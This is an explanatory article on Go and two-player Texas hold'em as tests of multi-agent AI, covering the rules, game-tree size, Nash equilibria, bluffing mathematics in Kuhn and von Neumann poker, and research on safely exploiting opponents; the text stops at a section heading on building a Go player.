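# Go and Texas hold'em as tests of multi-agent AI

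## The rules of the two games and why researchers test on them

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 3,000 years ago. Texas hold'em is the form of poker that decides the annual World Series of Poker championship. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use both to test multi-agent AI, meaning programs whose success depends on other players' choices as well as their own. The most important difference between the games is that both Go players see the whole board, while each hold'em player has two cards that nobody else can see.

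The landmark result in Go came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Specialised programs beat professionals at two-player hold'em soon afterwards. Researchers now also use both games to test general language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Go

Go is played on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. One player has black stones and the other white. They take turns placing a stone on an empty point, starting with Black. Once placed, stones do not move, and they leave the board only when captured.

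Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Diagonal neighbours do not count. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, set out the order of events within a move: the player puts down the stone, removes any opposing groups without liberties, and then removes any group of their own without liberties. Because opposing groups are removed first, a stone played on a completely surrounded point survives if it captures something, since the capture opens a liberty. If it captures nothing, the player loses the stone, and some rule sets, including the Japanese, forbid such a move.

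Most fighting in Go is about which groups can avoid capture for good. If a white group encloses a single empty point and black stones block it on every outer side, Black can play on that point, which takes the group's last liberty and removes it from the board. If the group encloses two separate points, Black would have to fill both, but a black stone on either one is captured at once because the white group still has the other as a liberty. Players call these points eyes, and a group with two eyes is alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead, and human players tend to agree on this and leave the stones in place until the end. Exceptions include two opposing groups that share liberties neither side dares to fill. Working out whether a large group can live may mean looking dozens of moves ahead.

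Without a further rule, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The basic ko rule bans immediate recapture. Many rule sets use a broader rule, superko, which bans any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Tromp and Farnebäck distinguish two forms: one forbids every repeated position, and the other, used in the American rules, forbids a repeat only when the same player is to move. Either way, a player who wants to retake the stone must first play somewhere else, so a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another.

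A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Rule sets differ most in how they score the result. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, players count the points their living stones occupy plus the empty points they surround. Under territory scoring, the Japanese method, they count surrounded empty points plus captured stones. The two methods nearly always produce the same winner. Computer matches tend to use area scoring because a program can apply it mechanically. The strictest computer version treats every stone still on the board as alive, so a player must capture a dead group to get credit for it.

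Moving first is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board, commonly between two and nine. The number of stones needed to make the games even roughly measures the gap in strength between two players, or between a player and a program.

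### Heads-up Texas hold'em

Hold'em tables commonly seat eight to ten people, but most of the research concerns the two-player form, called heads-up. Before the cards are dealt, one player must put a small blind into the pot and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. These forced bets give the players chips to compete for from the start.

Each player then receives two private cards from an ordinary 52-card deck, and the first round of betting follows. Three shared cards are dealt face up on the table (the flop), and the players bet again. A fourth shared card (the turn) and a fifth (the river) are each followed by another round of betting. If neither player has given up by then, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot. If the hands are equal, the players split it. From weakest to strongest,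 the hands are high card, pair, two pair, three of a kind, straight, flush, full house, four of a kind and straight flush.

In each round, a player facing a bet can fold and concede the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise it. With no bet to match, a player can bet or check, which costs nothing. A player whose opponent folds wins the pot without showing any cards, so a bluff can win with a worthless hand. Acting last in a round is an advantage because that player has seen the opponent's action, so the two players swap positions after every hand.

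Hold'em has two main betting structures. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet. Billings, Papp and colleagues, in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, give the example of $10 bets in the first two rounds and $20 bets in the last two, with at most three raises per round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a small minimum up to their stack, which is all the chips they have. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, describes the version that researchers made standard at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where their programs played each other from 2006. The blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, so winnings can be added up across hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, still use the same blinds and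 stacks for their public test of poker programs and language models.

### The vocabulary of games

Researchers describe both games with the same terms, starting with the game tree, a diagram of everything that could happen. Its root is the start of the game, each branch is a legal move, and each path from root to tip is one complete game. In Go, Black can place the first stone on any of 361 points and White can reply on any of the remaining 360, which makes 129,960 possible openings after one stone each. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the typical number of legal moves in chess at about 30, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities.

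The payoffs at the tips of the game tree are zero-sum in both games, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Casino poker is an exception because the house takes a share of each pot, but research versions leave this out. In Go, a half-point win counts the same as a fifty-point win, so a program that is well ahead can give up points for safety. In hold'em, the amount won or lost matters, so a player can be right to call even when they will probably lose the hand. Billings and colleagues describe a player who faces a $20 bet on the river with only a 20% chance of holding the better hand. If the pot now contains $100, calling earns $4 on average, since the player wins $100 one time in five and loses $20 the other four. If the pot contains $60, the same call loses $4 on average.

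In hold'em, the shuffle determines which cards appear. Game theorists treat it as a chance move, made by neither player, with known probabilities. Go has no chance moves once the players have settled who takes Black.

Go has perfect information, which means that every player knows everything that has happened so far. Hold'em has imperfect information because players can't see each other's cards. Hidden information is different from chance, though the two are easy to confuse. *Available games*, the catalogue of the OpenSpiel software library for research on games, includes games that have one without the other, such as backgammon, which has dice but perfect information, and Phantom Go, which has no chance but imperfect information because each player sees only their own stones.

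Hold'em is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see each other's cards. A player with an ace and a queen, looking at a flop of three, four and jack, cannot tell which two of the 47 unseen cards the opponent has. The 1,081 possible pairs create 1,081 situations that look identical to the player, who has to choose one way of acting for all of them. A group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move is called an information set. In Go, every information set contains a single situation, while in heads-up no-limit hold'em the average set contains about a thousand, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

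A player can still reason about what the set contains. Billings and colleagues worked through this same ace-queen hand and found that, of the 1,081 holdings the opponent might have, 444 are better, 9 are equal and 628 are worse. With ties counted as half, the ace-queen ranks ahead of 58.5% of them. But that figure treats all holdings as equally likely, and they are not. An opponent with a jack and a four now has two pair, yet most players would have folded such a weak starting hand before the flop. A bet on the flop then makes strong hands more likely. Poker players call the resulting probabilities a range, and most of the skill in reading an opponent is keeping that range accurate.

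In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for choosing a move in every situation that could arise. Shannon's paper gives deliberately silly examples of a pure and a mixed strategy. A program that numbers the legal moves and always plays the first has a pure strategy, because it always makes the same move in the same position. A program that picks from the list at random has a mixed strategy. Shannon remarked that both play terribly.

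A pure strategy is enough for Go. Shannon took the argument for this from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It works backwards from the end of the game. Every finished game has a winner, because half-point komi rules out ties. One move earlier, the player to move can force a win if any available move leads to a win for them, and otherwise the opponent can. The superko rule keeps the game finite, so repeating this step eventually reaches the empty board and shows that every position is a forced win for one side. A player who knew which side could win from each position would never need to hide anything or choose moves at random. Shannon noted that two such players at chess would look at the pieces and settle the game before making a move, with one of them resigning or offering a draw.

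Another of Shannon's arguments explains why komi goes to White. Suppose that chess players were allowed to pass. If the first player has a winning move, they make it. If not, they pass, and the opponent faces the mirror image of the same position, again without a winning move. The first player can therefore always get at least a draw. Go players can pass, so without komi, perfect play would give Black at least a tie. The argument does not determine how many points would fairly compensate White, so that number comes from experience.

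Self-play means training a program on games against itself or its earlier versions. A Go program in self-play chooses the moves for both colours, records who won, and uses the result to adjust its evaluations of the positions in that game.

### Why a poker player has to bluff

Hold'em is too large to work through by hand, but a smaller model that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944 can show why mixing matters. Two players each put one unit into the pot. Instead of cards, each receives a private random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Player I can check or bet a fixed amount. After a check, the players immediately compare numbers for the two units in the pot. After a bet, Player II either folds or calls.

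Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, derive the solution for any size of bet. When the bet equals the pot of two units, Player I should bet with numbers above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with those in between. Player II should call with numbers above 5/9. If both follow this plan, Player I gains an average of 1/9 of a unit per hand.

The bets below 1/9 are bluffs. Without them, a bet from Player I would always mean a number above 7/9, and Player II would fold almost everything, so the strong numbers would earn little beyond the pot. Player I bluffs just often enough that Player II does equally well by calling or folding with a middling number. Player I bets with strong numbers 2/9 of the time and with bluffs 1/9 of the time, so one bet in three is a bluff. A middling caller wins four units against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses two against a strong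 number. One third of four equals two thirds of two, so calling gains nothing on average, the same as folding. If Player I bluffed more often, Player II would profit by calling with every middling number, and if less often, Player II would save money by folding them all.

It makes sense to bluff with the worst numbers and check with decent ones, such as 0.4. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that a bluffer expects to lose if called, whichever weak number they hold, so a better number adds little to a bluff. It adds a good deal to a check, where the higher number wins the pot.

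Player I never has to randomize in this solution, because the random numbers vary so finely that Player I can bluff the right share of the time just by choosing which numbers to bet. A hold'em player has only 1,326 possible private hands, many of them equivalent before the flop, and usually cannot get the right proportions that way. Good play then requires a mixed strategy, in which the player sometimes raises and sometimes calls with the same hand in the same situation. A player who always raises with strong hands and always calls with middling ones reveals their cards through their betting, even if each decision would work well against an inattentive opponent.

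A poker player also cannot work out the best play for one hand on its own, and this separates poker from Go more deeply than the cards do. In von Neumann's model, the value of a bet with 0.95 depends on how often Player I would have bet with 0.05, even though Player I holds only one number in each hand. Player II cannot tell the two bets apart and has to answer both in the same way. A Go player needs only the position on the board and, for the superko rule, the record of earlier positions, and can ignore everything that might have happened instead. Yin and colleagues identify the inability to treat one part of the game in isolation as a main reason why imperfect-information games are harder to solve.

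### How large the games are

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². Most of these are illegal because they contain a group without liberties, which the rules would already have removed from the board. On a two-by-two board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal, but on the full board only about 1.2% are. Tromp and Farnebäck computed the exact number of legal positions, roughly 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, using more than 250,000 hours of processor time, and announced the result in January 2016.

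Players can reach the same position by many routes, so Go has far more possible games than positions. Even the two-by-two board, with 57 positions, allows 386,356,909,593 different games.

Johanson counted the decision points, also called information sets, in hold'em. The limit game has 3.194 × 10¹⁴, of which 3.186 × 10¹⁴ are on the river. The river figure is the number of ways a player can see the cards multiplied by the number of betting situations. A player who reaches the river has seen two private cards, then three shared cards, then one, then one more, which can happen in 1,326 × 19,600 × 47 × 46 ways, or about 56 billion. The betting can continue past the first round in 7 ways, and past the flop and the turn in 9 ways each. The river betting then has 10 points at which a player must decide.

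No such formula works for the no-limit game, because what a player can bet on the river depends on every earlier bet. Johanson wrote a program that counts how many betting sequences lead to each combination of remaining chips and outstanding bet, without enumerating them. For the standard game with 20,000 chips, it gave 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

That number is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of it comes from fine distinctions between bet sizes. In 2009 the same competition used blinds of $1 and $2 with $400 stacks. The cards, the rules and the stack depth of 200 big blinds were the same, but bets came in coarser steps. That version has 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ decision points, more than a hundred orders of magnitude fewer. Johanson doubted that a player gains much from telling a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000.

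| | Go | Heads-up hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | Each player's two private cards |
| Chance | None after the choice of colours | The deal of private and shared cards |
| Length | Often more than 200 moves | A few decisions per hand, with thousands of hands in a serious match |
| Size | About 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points (limit); 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ (standard no-limit) |
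| Payoff | Win or loss | An amount of chips |
| Randomised play | Not needed for perfect play | Needed in general |

The sizes in the table measure different things. A Go position leaves out the order of the moves, while a hold'em decision point includes the full betting history, so it means little that 10¹⁷⁰ and 10¹⁶¹ are fairly close.

Size also does not explain why the two games call for different methods. Limit hold'em has fewer decision points than Go has legal positions on a six-by-six board, about 6.3 × 10¹⁶, but only hold'em requires bluffing. Bluffing is essential even in von Neumann's model, where each player decides at most once. Limit hold'em also took longer to solve than checkers, a larger game. Checkers has around 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and researchers solved it in 2007, meaning that they computed a strategy no opponent can beat. Limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, even when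 every combination of both players' cards counts separately. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced an essentially complete solution in 2015, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. By their account, it was the first for any nontrivial imperfect-information game that people play competitively. More computing power helped, but they also needed algorithms of a kind that checkers does not require.

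### Why researchers chose these games

Mathematicians studied poker before they studied Go. According to Stanford's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game Theory*, von Neumann played poker occasionally and not very well, and noticed that probability alone was a poor guide to it. He wanted to describe bluffing in exact terms, which led to his 1928 paper on parlour games and to game theory, before there were computers to play against.

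When computers arrived, researchers turned to chess. Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, admitted that a chess program might have no practical use but gave four reasons for writing one. The moves and the goal are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. People think that playing chess well requires thought, so if a program succeeded, they would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow their definition of thinking. The game proceeds in discrete steps, which suits a digital machine. All four reasons also apply to Go and hold'em.

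Chess then turned out to reward brute-force search far more than other abilities. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) has compared the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics, but it also notes that researchers reduced the challenge to deep brute-force search. Researchers could move on to a game of the same type in which brute force would fail, or to a game of a different type.

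Go positions are hard for a program to evaluate. For chess, Shannon had sketched how a program could judge a position without searching to the end of the game, by adding up the pieces: nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn, with small corrections for things like mobility. The sum is crude, but it works well enough when combined with search. Go has no equivalent because all stones are alike. A stone's value depends on whether its group will live and what it surrounds, which may not be clear for another hundred moves. Searching deeper did not solve the problem either, because Go has ten times as many legal moves as chess.

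Billings and colleagues made the case for poker in 1998. They argued that Deep Blue had only confirmed what people had expected of brute force for decades, and that poker has six features of real decisions that chess lacks or has only in part. These are imperfect knowledge, several competing agents, risk management, the need to model other agents, deception, and unreliable information. They had trading and business negotiation in mind. Later research settled on the heads-up game, which keeps five of these features but has only one opponent. This made the mathematics manageable but the game less like real decisions. Billings and colleagues also quoted two other researchers, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

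The games also have practical advantages. Their rules are complete, so no one can dispute whether a move was legal, and a few lines of code can work out the result without a human grader. A program can therefore generate its own training material through self-play, using only computing time. Provost and colleagues report that GTO Wizard AI, the poker program they use as the opponent in their test, trained this way on hundreds of millions of hands, more than a professional player could get through in a lifetime.

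Both games have large communities of experts who have studied them for money or prestige, so researchers can compare programs with these experts and get results that outsiders understand. The comparison is expensive in poker, where luck hides skill over short stretches. Provost and colleagues point out that matches against top professionals can take weeks to produce a clear result, and that few research groups can afford to pay what such players could earn elsewhere.

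Opponents also adapt. Billings and colleagues noted that human players quickly exploit anyone predictable, even someone who is otherwise strong. A fixed set of solved poker problems, such as the 11,000 in an earlier benchmark that Provost and colleagues discuss, can test whether a program knows the right answers to those problems, but not how well it plays once an opponent starts steering it into situations where it is weak.

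Researchers choose between the two games according to which skill they want to isolate. Go has no luck or hidden information, so a program that loses an even game to a stronger one has misjudged positions or planned badly. That makes Go a fairly clean test of evaluation and long-range planning in a game tree too large to search exhaustively. Hold'em also has a large tree, but a hand ends after a few decisions, so long plans matter less. The difficulty is in using private information without revealing it. A player with two aces wants to bet a lot, but a large bet gives away information about the hand unless the player sometimes bets the same amount with a weak one. The player must also interpret the opponent's bets, which the opponent has good reason to make misleading.

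## Deciding what counts as good play

In Go, good play has an exact definition, although nobody can compute it in full. Every position has a value, which is the result if neither player makes another mistake, and a good move keeps that result. Hold'em needs a different definition, because a player cannot judge one hand on its own.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose a game of Go has only two decisions left. Black can play at A or B, and White then has two possible replies. After A, one reply lets Black win by 9.5 points and the other makes Black lose by 2.5. After B, Black wins by either 3.5 or 1.5. White will choose the reply that is worse for Black, so A is worth −2.5 to Black and B is worth +1.5, which means Black should play B. The average result after A is higher, but that doesn't matter against an opponent who can see the board and pick the right reply.

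Game theorists call this method backward induction. It takes the largest value wherever Black is to move and the smallest wherever White is. The same argument, applied to wins and losses instead of scores, shows why a pure strategy is enough for Go. Choosing at random between A (−2.5) and B (+1.5) would give Black an average of the two values, which is never better than B alone.

The general result is named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. For chess, it means that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because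 a player who wins after a position has repeated could have used the winning continuation the first time. Dénes König objected that this assumes the opponent would have made the same replies the first time. László Kalmár closed the gap about a year later and clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

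The theorem guarantees that Go has a winning strategy, but it is no practical help in finding it. A machine that had evaluated a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of the 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. Superko makes the task even larger, because backward induction has to treat the same board reached through different histories as separate cases. Go programs therefore have to estimate the values that backward induction would compute.

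### The minimax theorem and Nash equilibrium

Backward induction fails when cards are hidden, even in games small enough to search completely. A player facing a bet on the river cannot work out the value of calling without knowing how often the opponent bluffs. The opponent's best bluffing rate depends on how often the player calls, so neither decision can be solved before the other.

In 1928, von Neumann solved this problem by asking how much each player could guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who has to announce a pure strategy first will lose every time to an opponent who responds with the winning move. Mixed strategies remove the advantage of going second, because a player who announces that they will choose each move with probability 1/3 averages zero whatever the opponent does.

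The minimax theorem states that the gap closes in this way in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Let s be a strategy for Player I, t a strategy for Player II, and u(s, t) Player I's average winnings when they meet. Then

max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)] = v

The first expression is the most that Player I can guarantee when announcing first. The second is the least to which Player II can hold Player I when Player II announces first. The number v is the value of the game. Three more definitions follow from the same notation:

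- Player I's best response to t is a strategy s that makes u(s, t) as large as possible. Player II's best response to s is a strategy t that makes it as small as possible.
- A Nash equilibrium is a pair (s\*, t\*) in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so that u(s, t\*) ≤ u(s\*, t\*) ≤ u(s\*, t) for every s and t. No one gains by changing strategy alone.
- The exploitability of s is v − min over t of u(s, t), which is how much s loses, relative to the value of the game, against its best response.

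Published exploitability figures are not always comparable. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) averages the exploitability values of the two players' strategies, while the OpenSpiel library adds them, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes. OpenSpiel's figure is therefore twice as large for the same pair of strategies.

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. In an equilibrium u(s\*, t\*) = v, and by the right-hand half of the inequality, no t can push Player I's winnings below v. So s\* earns at least v on average against anyone, including an opponent who has read the strategy and prepared for it. The argument requires a zero-sum game, because only then does an opponent who departs from their best response necessarily leave Player I no worse off. It also fails with three players.

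In heads-up hold'em, one seat is better than the other, so the value for each seat need not be zero. But the players swap seats after every hand, so the two values cancel. A player with an equilibrium strategy for both seats will at least break even in the long run, although they can still lose any particular match through bad luck.

Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose (s₁, t₁) and (s₂, t₂) are both equilibria, but Player I uses s₁ and Player II uses t₂. Player I gets exactly v, because s₁ guarantees at least v and t₂ allows no more. Neither player can do better by switching, so (s₁, t₂) is also an equilibrium. This is not true of games in general. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they are not safe if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A poker program can compute any one equilibrium,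 regardless of which one its opponent has chosen. Most strong programs only get close to one, often with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that improves a strategy through repeated small corrections.

### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a game that is small enough to check by hand but still requires bluffing. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. Player I can check or bet one chip. After a bet, Player II calls or folds. After a check, Player II can check, which ends the hand, or bet one chip, in which case Player I calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

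Even in this game, Player I has 27 pure strategies and Player II has 64. Most are easy to discard. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Player I has no reason to open by betting with a queen, since an opponent with a king will call and one with a jack will fold. The equilibrium probabilities for the remaining decisions are as follows, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| | Jack | Queen | King |
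|---|---|---|---|
| Player I bets first | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player I checks, then calls a bet | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Player II bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player II calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Player II has a single equilibrium strategy, while Player I has infinitely many. At one extreme Player I never bets first, and at the other they always bet a king and bluff with a third of their jacks. In between, they sometimes check the king, which Kuhn called underbidding, and bluff with the jack one third as often as they bet the king. All these strategies do equally well against Player II's equilibrium strategy.

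The bluffing frequencies make the opponent indifferent between two actions. Player II's calling frequency does the same to Player I, who can check or bluff with a jack. Checking always loses the ante, so it is worth −1. If Player I bluffs, Player II has the king half the time, calls, and wins two chips. The other half of the time, Player II has the queen and calls with probability 1/3 and otherwise folds, so the bluff earns (1/3 × −2) + (2/3 × 1) = 0 on average. Overall, the bluff is worth (−2 + 0) / 2 = −1, the same as checking. If Player II called less often with the queen, Player I should bluff with every jack.

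The value of the game is easiest to calculate with α = 0, when Player I always checks. Suppose Player I has the queen and Player II the jack. Player II checks two thirds of the time and loses one chip. When Player II bluffs, Player I calls a third of the time to win two chips and otherwise folds and loses one, which averages zero. This deal is therefore worth 2/3 to Player I. The six deals are equally likely:

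| Player I's card | Player II's card | Player I's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Dividing by six shows that Player I loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, even with perfect play. Kuhn thought this was probably because Player I has to act first. In von Neumann's model the first player comes out ahead, but there Player II cannot bet after a check.

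### A pot-sized bet in hold'em

The last betting round of a hold'em hand sometimes resembles a simpler model in Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker*. Player I knows whether their hand is certain to win or certain to lose, while Player II knows only the probability of each. Player I can check or bet, and Player II can call or fold.

If the pot is $100 and Player I bets $100, one bet in three should be a bluff, as in von Neumann's model, because Player II risks $100 to win $200 by calling. Player II should call half the time, because a bluff risks $100 to win $100 and so breaks even when it succeeds half the time. If Player II folded more often, Player I could profit by bluffing with every losing hand.

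*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives an example in which Player I has the winning hand a quarter of the time and should bluff with one sixth of the losing hands. Out of 24 hands, Player I bets with the 6 winners and bluffs with 3 of the 18 losers. Player II calls half the time, because the calling rate depends only on the size of the bet. The exception is when Player I has the winning hand more than two thirds of the time. Bluffs then make up less than a third of bets even if Player I bluffs with every losing hand, so Player II should always fold.

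For a pot of size P and a bet of size B, bluffs should make up B / (P + 2B) of the bets, and the opponent should call with probability P / (P + B). For a half-pot bet, one bet in four should be a bluff, and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. Kuhn's game follows the same formulas, with a bet of one chip into a pot of two. Player I bets with one jack for every three kings. When Player I bets with a jack, Player II calls with every king and a third of the queens, or two thirds of the time overall.

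When Kuhn raised the bet to twice the ante, the size of the pot, bluffing disappeared from the solution. A pot-sized bluff loses money unless the opponent folds at least half the time. A player with a jack faces a king half the time, so the bluff can only break even, and only if the opponent always folds a queen. How much a player should bluff therefore depends on both the size of the bet and how many strong hands the opponent can have.

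The one-in-three rule also applies only to the last bet. With two rounds of pot-sized betting and no new cards, Ferguson and Ferguson found that a player should start with many more bluffs and abandon some of them. Of every nine bets in the first round, five are bluffs. If the opponent calls, the bettor gives up on three of the bluffs and bets again with the other two and the four winning hands, so one in three of the final bets is a bluff. In real hands, the two players rarely agree on how likely a winning hand is, and the caller's own cards change the odds by ruling out some of the hands the bettor could have.

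### Losing to nobody or winning the most

An equilibrium strategy gives a player the best guarantee against every opponent, but it is usually not the most profitable choice against a particular one. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy averages zero against this player, as it does against everyone. Always choosing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 per game. But once the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every game.

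There are also strategies in between, and some are better than others.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain against the rock-lover | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1/9, 7/9, 1/9 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The third strategy plays the equilibrium a third of the time and paper otherwise. The second strategy has the same gain at half the risk because it takes probability only from scissors, the move that does worst against rock. It leaves rock at its equilibrium probability, which limits the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

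The case for equilibrium play is strongest when the opponent is unknown, skilled or able to adapt. It needs no information about the opponent, who cannot trick it by faking a weakness. In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, it can also win money, because opponents make errors such as calling with hopeless hands. Frank Lantz, who writes the blog *Donkeyspace*, says of poker that "if you're playing perfectly against a drunk tourist, you're playing badly." The case for exploitation is that it can win much more from such errors than equilibrium play does.

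*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured the difference in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. The researchers trained a neural network against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, and gave it a record of earlier hands against the current opponent. It won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the flawed players it had trained with, and about the same against new ones. With the record hidden, the same network won only 0.54 against the familiar players, and an equilibrium strategy won less than that. But these opponents were crude. One raised 95% of the time regardless of its cards, and another almost always folded. None of them changed strategy in response to losing, so the experiment measures the benefit of exploiting opponents but involves little of the danger.

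Lantz argues that perfect play and good play also differ in Go. His example is a 2026 match in which the professional Shin Jinseo received two handicap stones against KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. With two extra black stones on the board, every move by White presumably loses against perfect play, so backward induction is little help in choosing one. The useful moves are those that this particular opponent is likely to answer wrongly. KataGo has a handicap mode for this purpose, with a network trained to play against a version of itself that searches less. In that mode it makes aggressive moves that a stronger opponent could refute. The organisers had turned some of these features down for the match, and Shin won two of the three games.

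A Go player, like a poker player, can choose between the move that is best against everyone and the one that is best against this opponent. If only winning counts, an ideal Go player would need to make that choice only in a lost position, because perfect play from a won position beats everyone. A poker player always faces the choice, because the amount won matters and even a perfect strategy doesn't win as much as possible from every opponent.

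### Exploiting an opponent safely

A best response is only as good as the player's model of the opponent. After a few dozen hands, the player is still guessing at most of the opponent's strategy, and a response to a wrong guess can be far more exploitable than the opponent was. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to exploit opponents while limiting the possible loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines the strict version as exploiting mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. A looser version allows any strategy whose exploitability stays below a set limit.

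One method, the restricted Nash response, solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of them with probability p and can otherwise do anything. With p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any p between 2/3 and 8/9 gives the second strategy in the table, so the method automatically finds the compromise that gives up less.

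Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a poker agent around this method. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in each type of situation. When a frequency clearly differs from equilibrium, the agent adds to its model of the opponent the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using one, it calculates the best response to the complete new strategy and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds the budget. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so an error in the model can reduce the agent's profit but cannot cause it to exceed the budget.

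In Leduc hold'em, against 24 scripted opponents, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a more cautious rule that exploited an opponent only once doing so was proven profitable. Against one opponent with many small flaws, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. With the same model and the same p, a simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for the agent.

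This is good evidence that most of the danger in exploitation is avoidable, but only in small games. Leduc hold'em has 936 information sets, and the agent can search all of them for a best response. Nobody can do that in no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini point out that programs for the full game also start from only an approximate equilibrium, so they cannot guarantee the value of the game. They propose using the worst-case result of the program's own strategy as the baseline instead, which makes safe exploitation possible for weaker programs but gives a weaker guarantee.

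Evidence also accumulates slowly. In a larger version of Leduc, Li and Huang found that short matches often ended before the agent could confirm any weakness. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) limits how much the agent may deviate over the whole session, so the agent has to decide whether to deviate now or wait for a better opportunity.

### Why a high win rate is not closeness to equilibrium

A player can win often and still be far from equilibrium, because a strategy's win rate depends on which opponents it plays, while its exploitability depends on how it does against the one opponent who would hurt it most. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing paper gives the highest possible win rate against an opponent who favors rock, but it is also as exploitable as a strategy can be, because an opponent who always chooses scissors would win every game.

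Counting the hands won is even more misleading. *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026) ran simple players against Slumbot, a strong public hold'em program. One that went all-in every time won 95.8% of 1,000 hands but lost 367,200 chips, because Slumbot folded most hands, giving up small pots, and called when it was likely to win a huge one. In the same thesis, a player that adapted to its opponents won more from weak players than Slumbot did, but failed to beat Slumbot. A thousand hands is a short poker match, but such a ranking is consistent with game theory.

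Even a good result against an equilibrium opponent is limited evidence of good play. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake: choosing an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent, and choosing among reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. An equilibrium opponent profits only from the first kind, because its own strategy makes the reasonable actions equally good. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses to anyone who notices the pattern. For the same reason, the near break-even results of Murgoci and colleagues against an equilibrium player do not establish that their network is hard to exploit; testing that would require an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

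## Building a strong Go player

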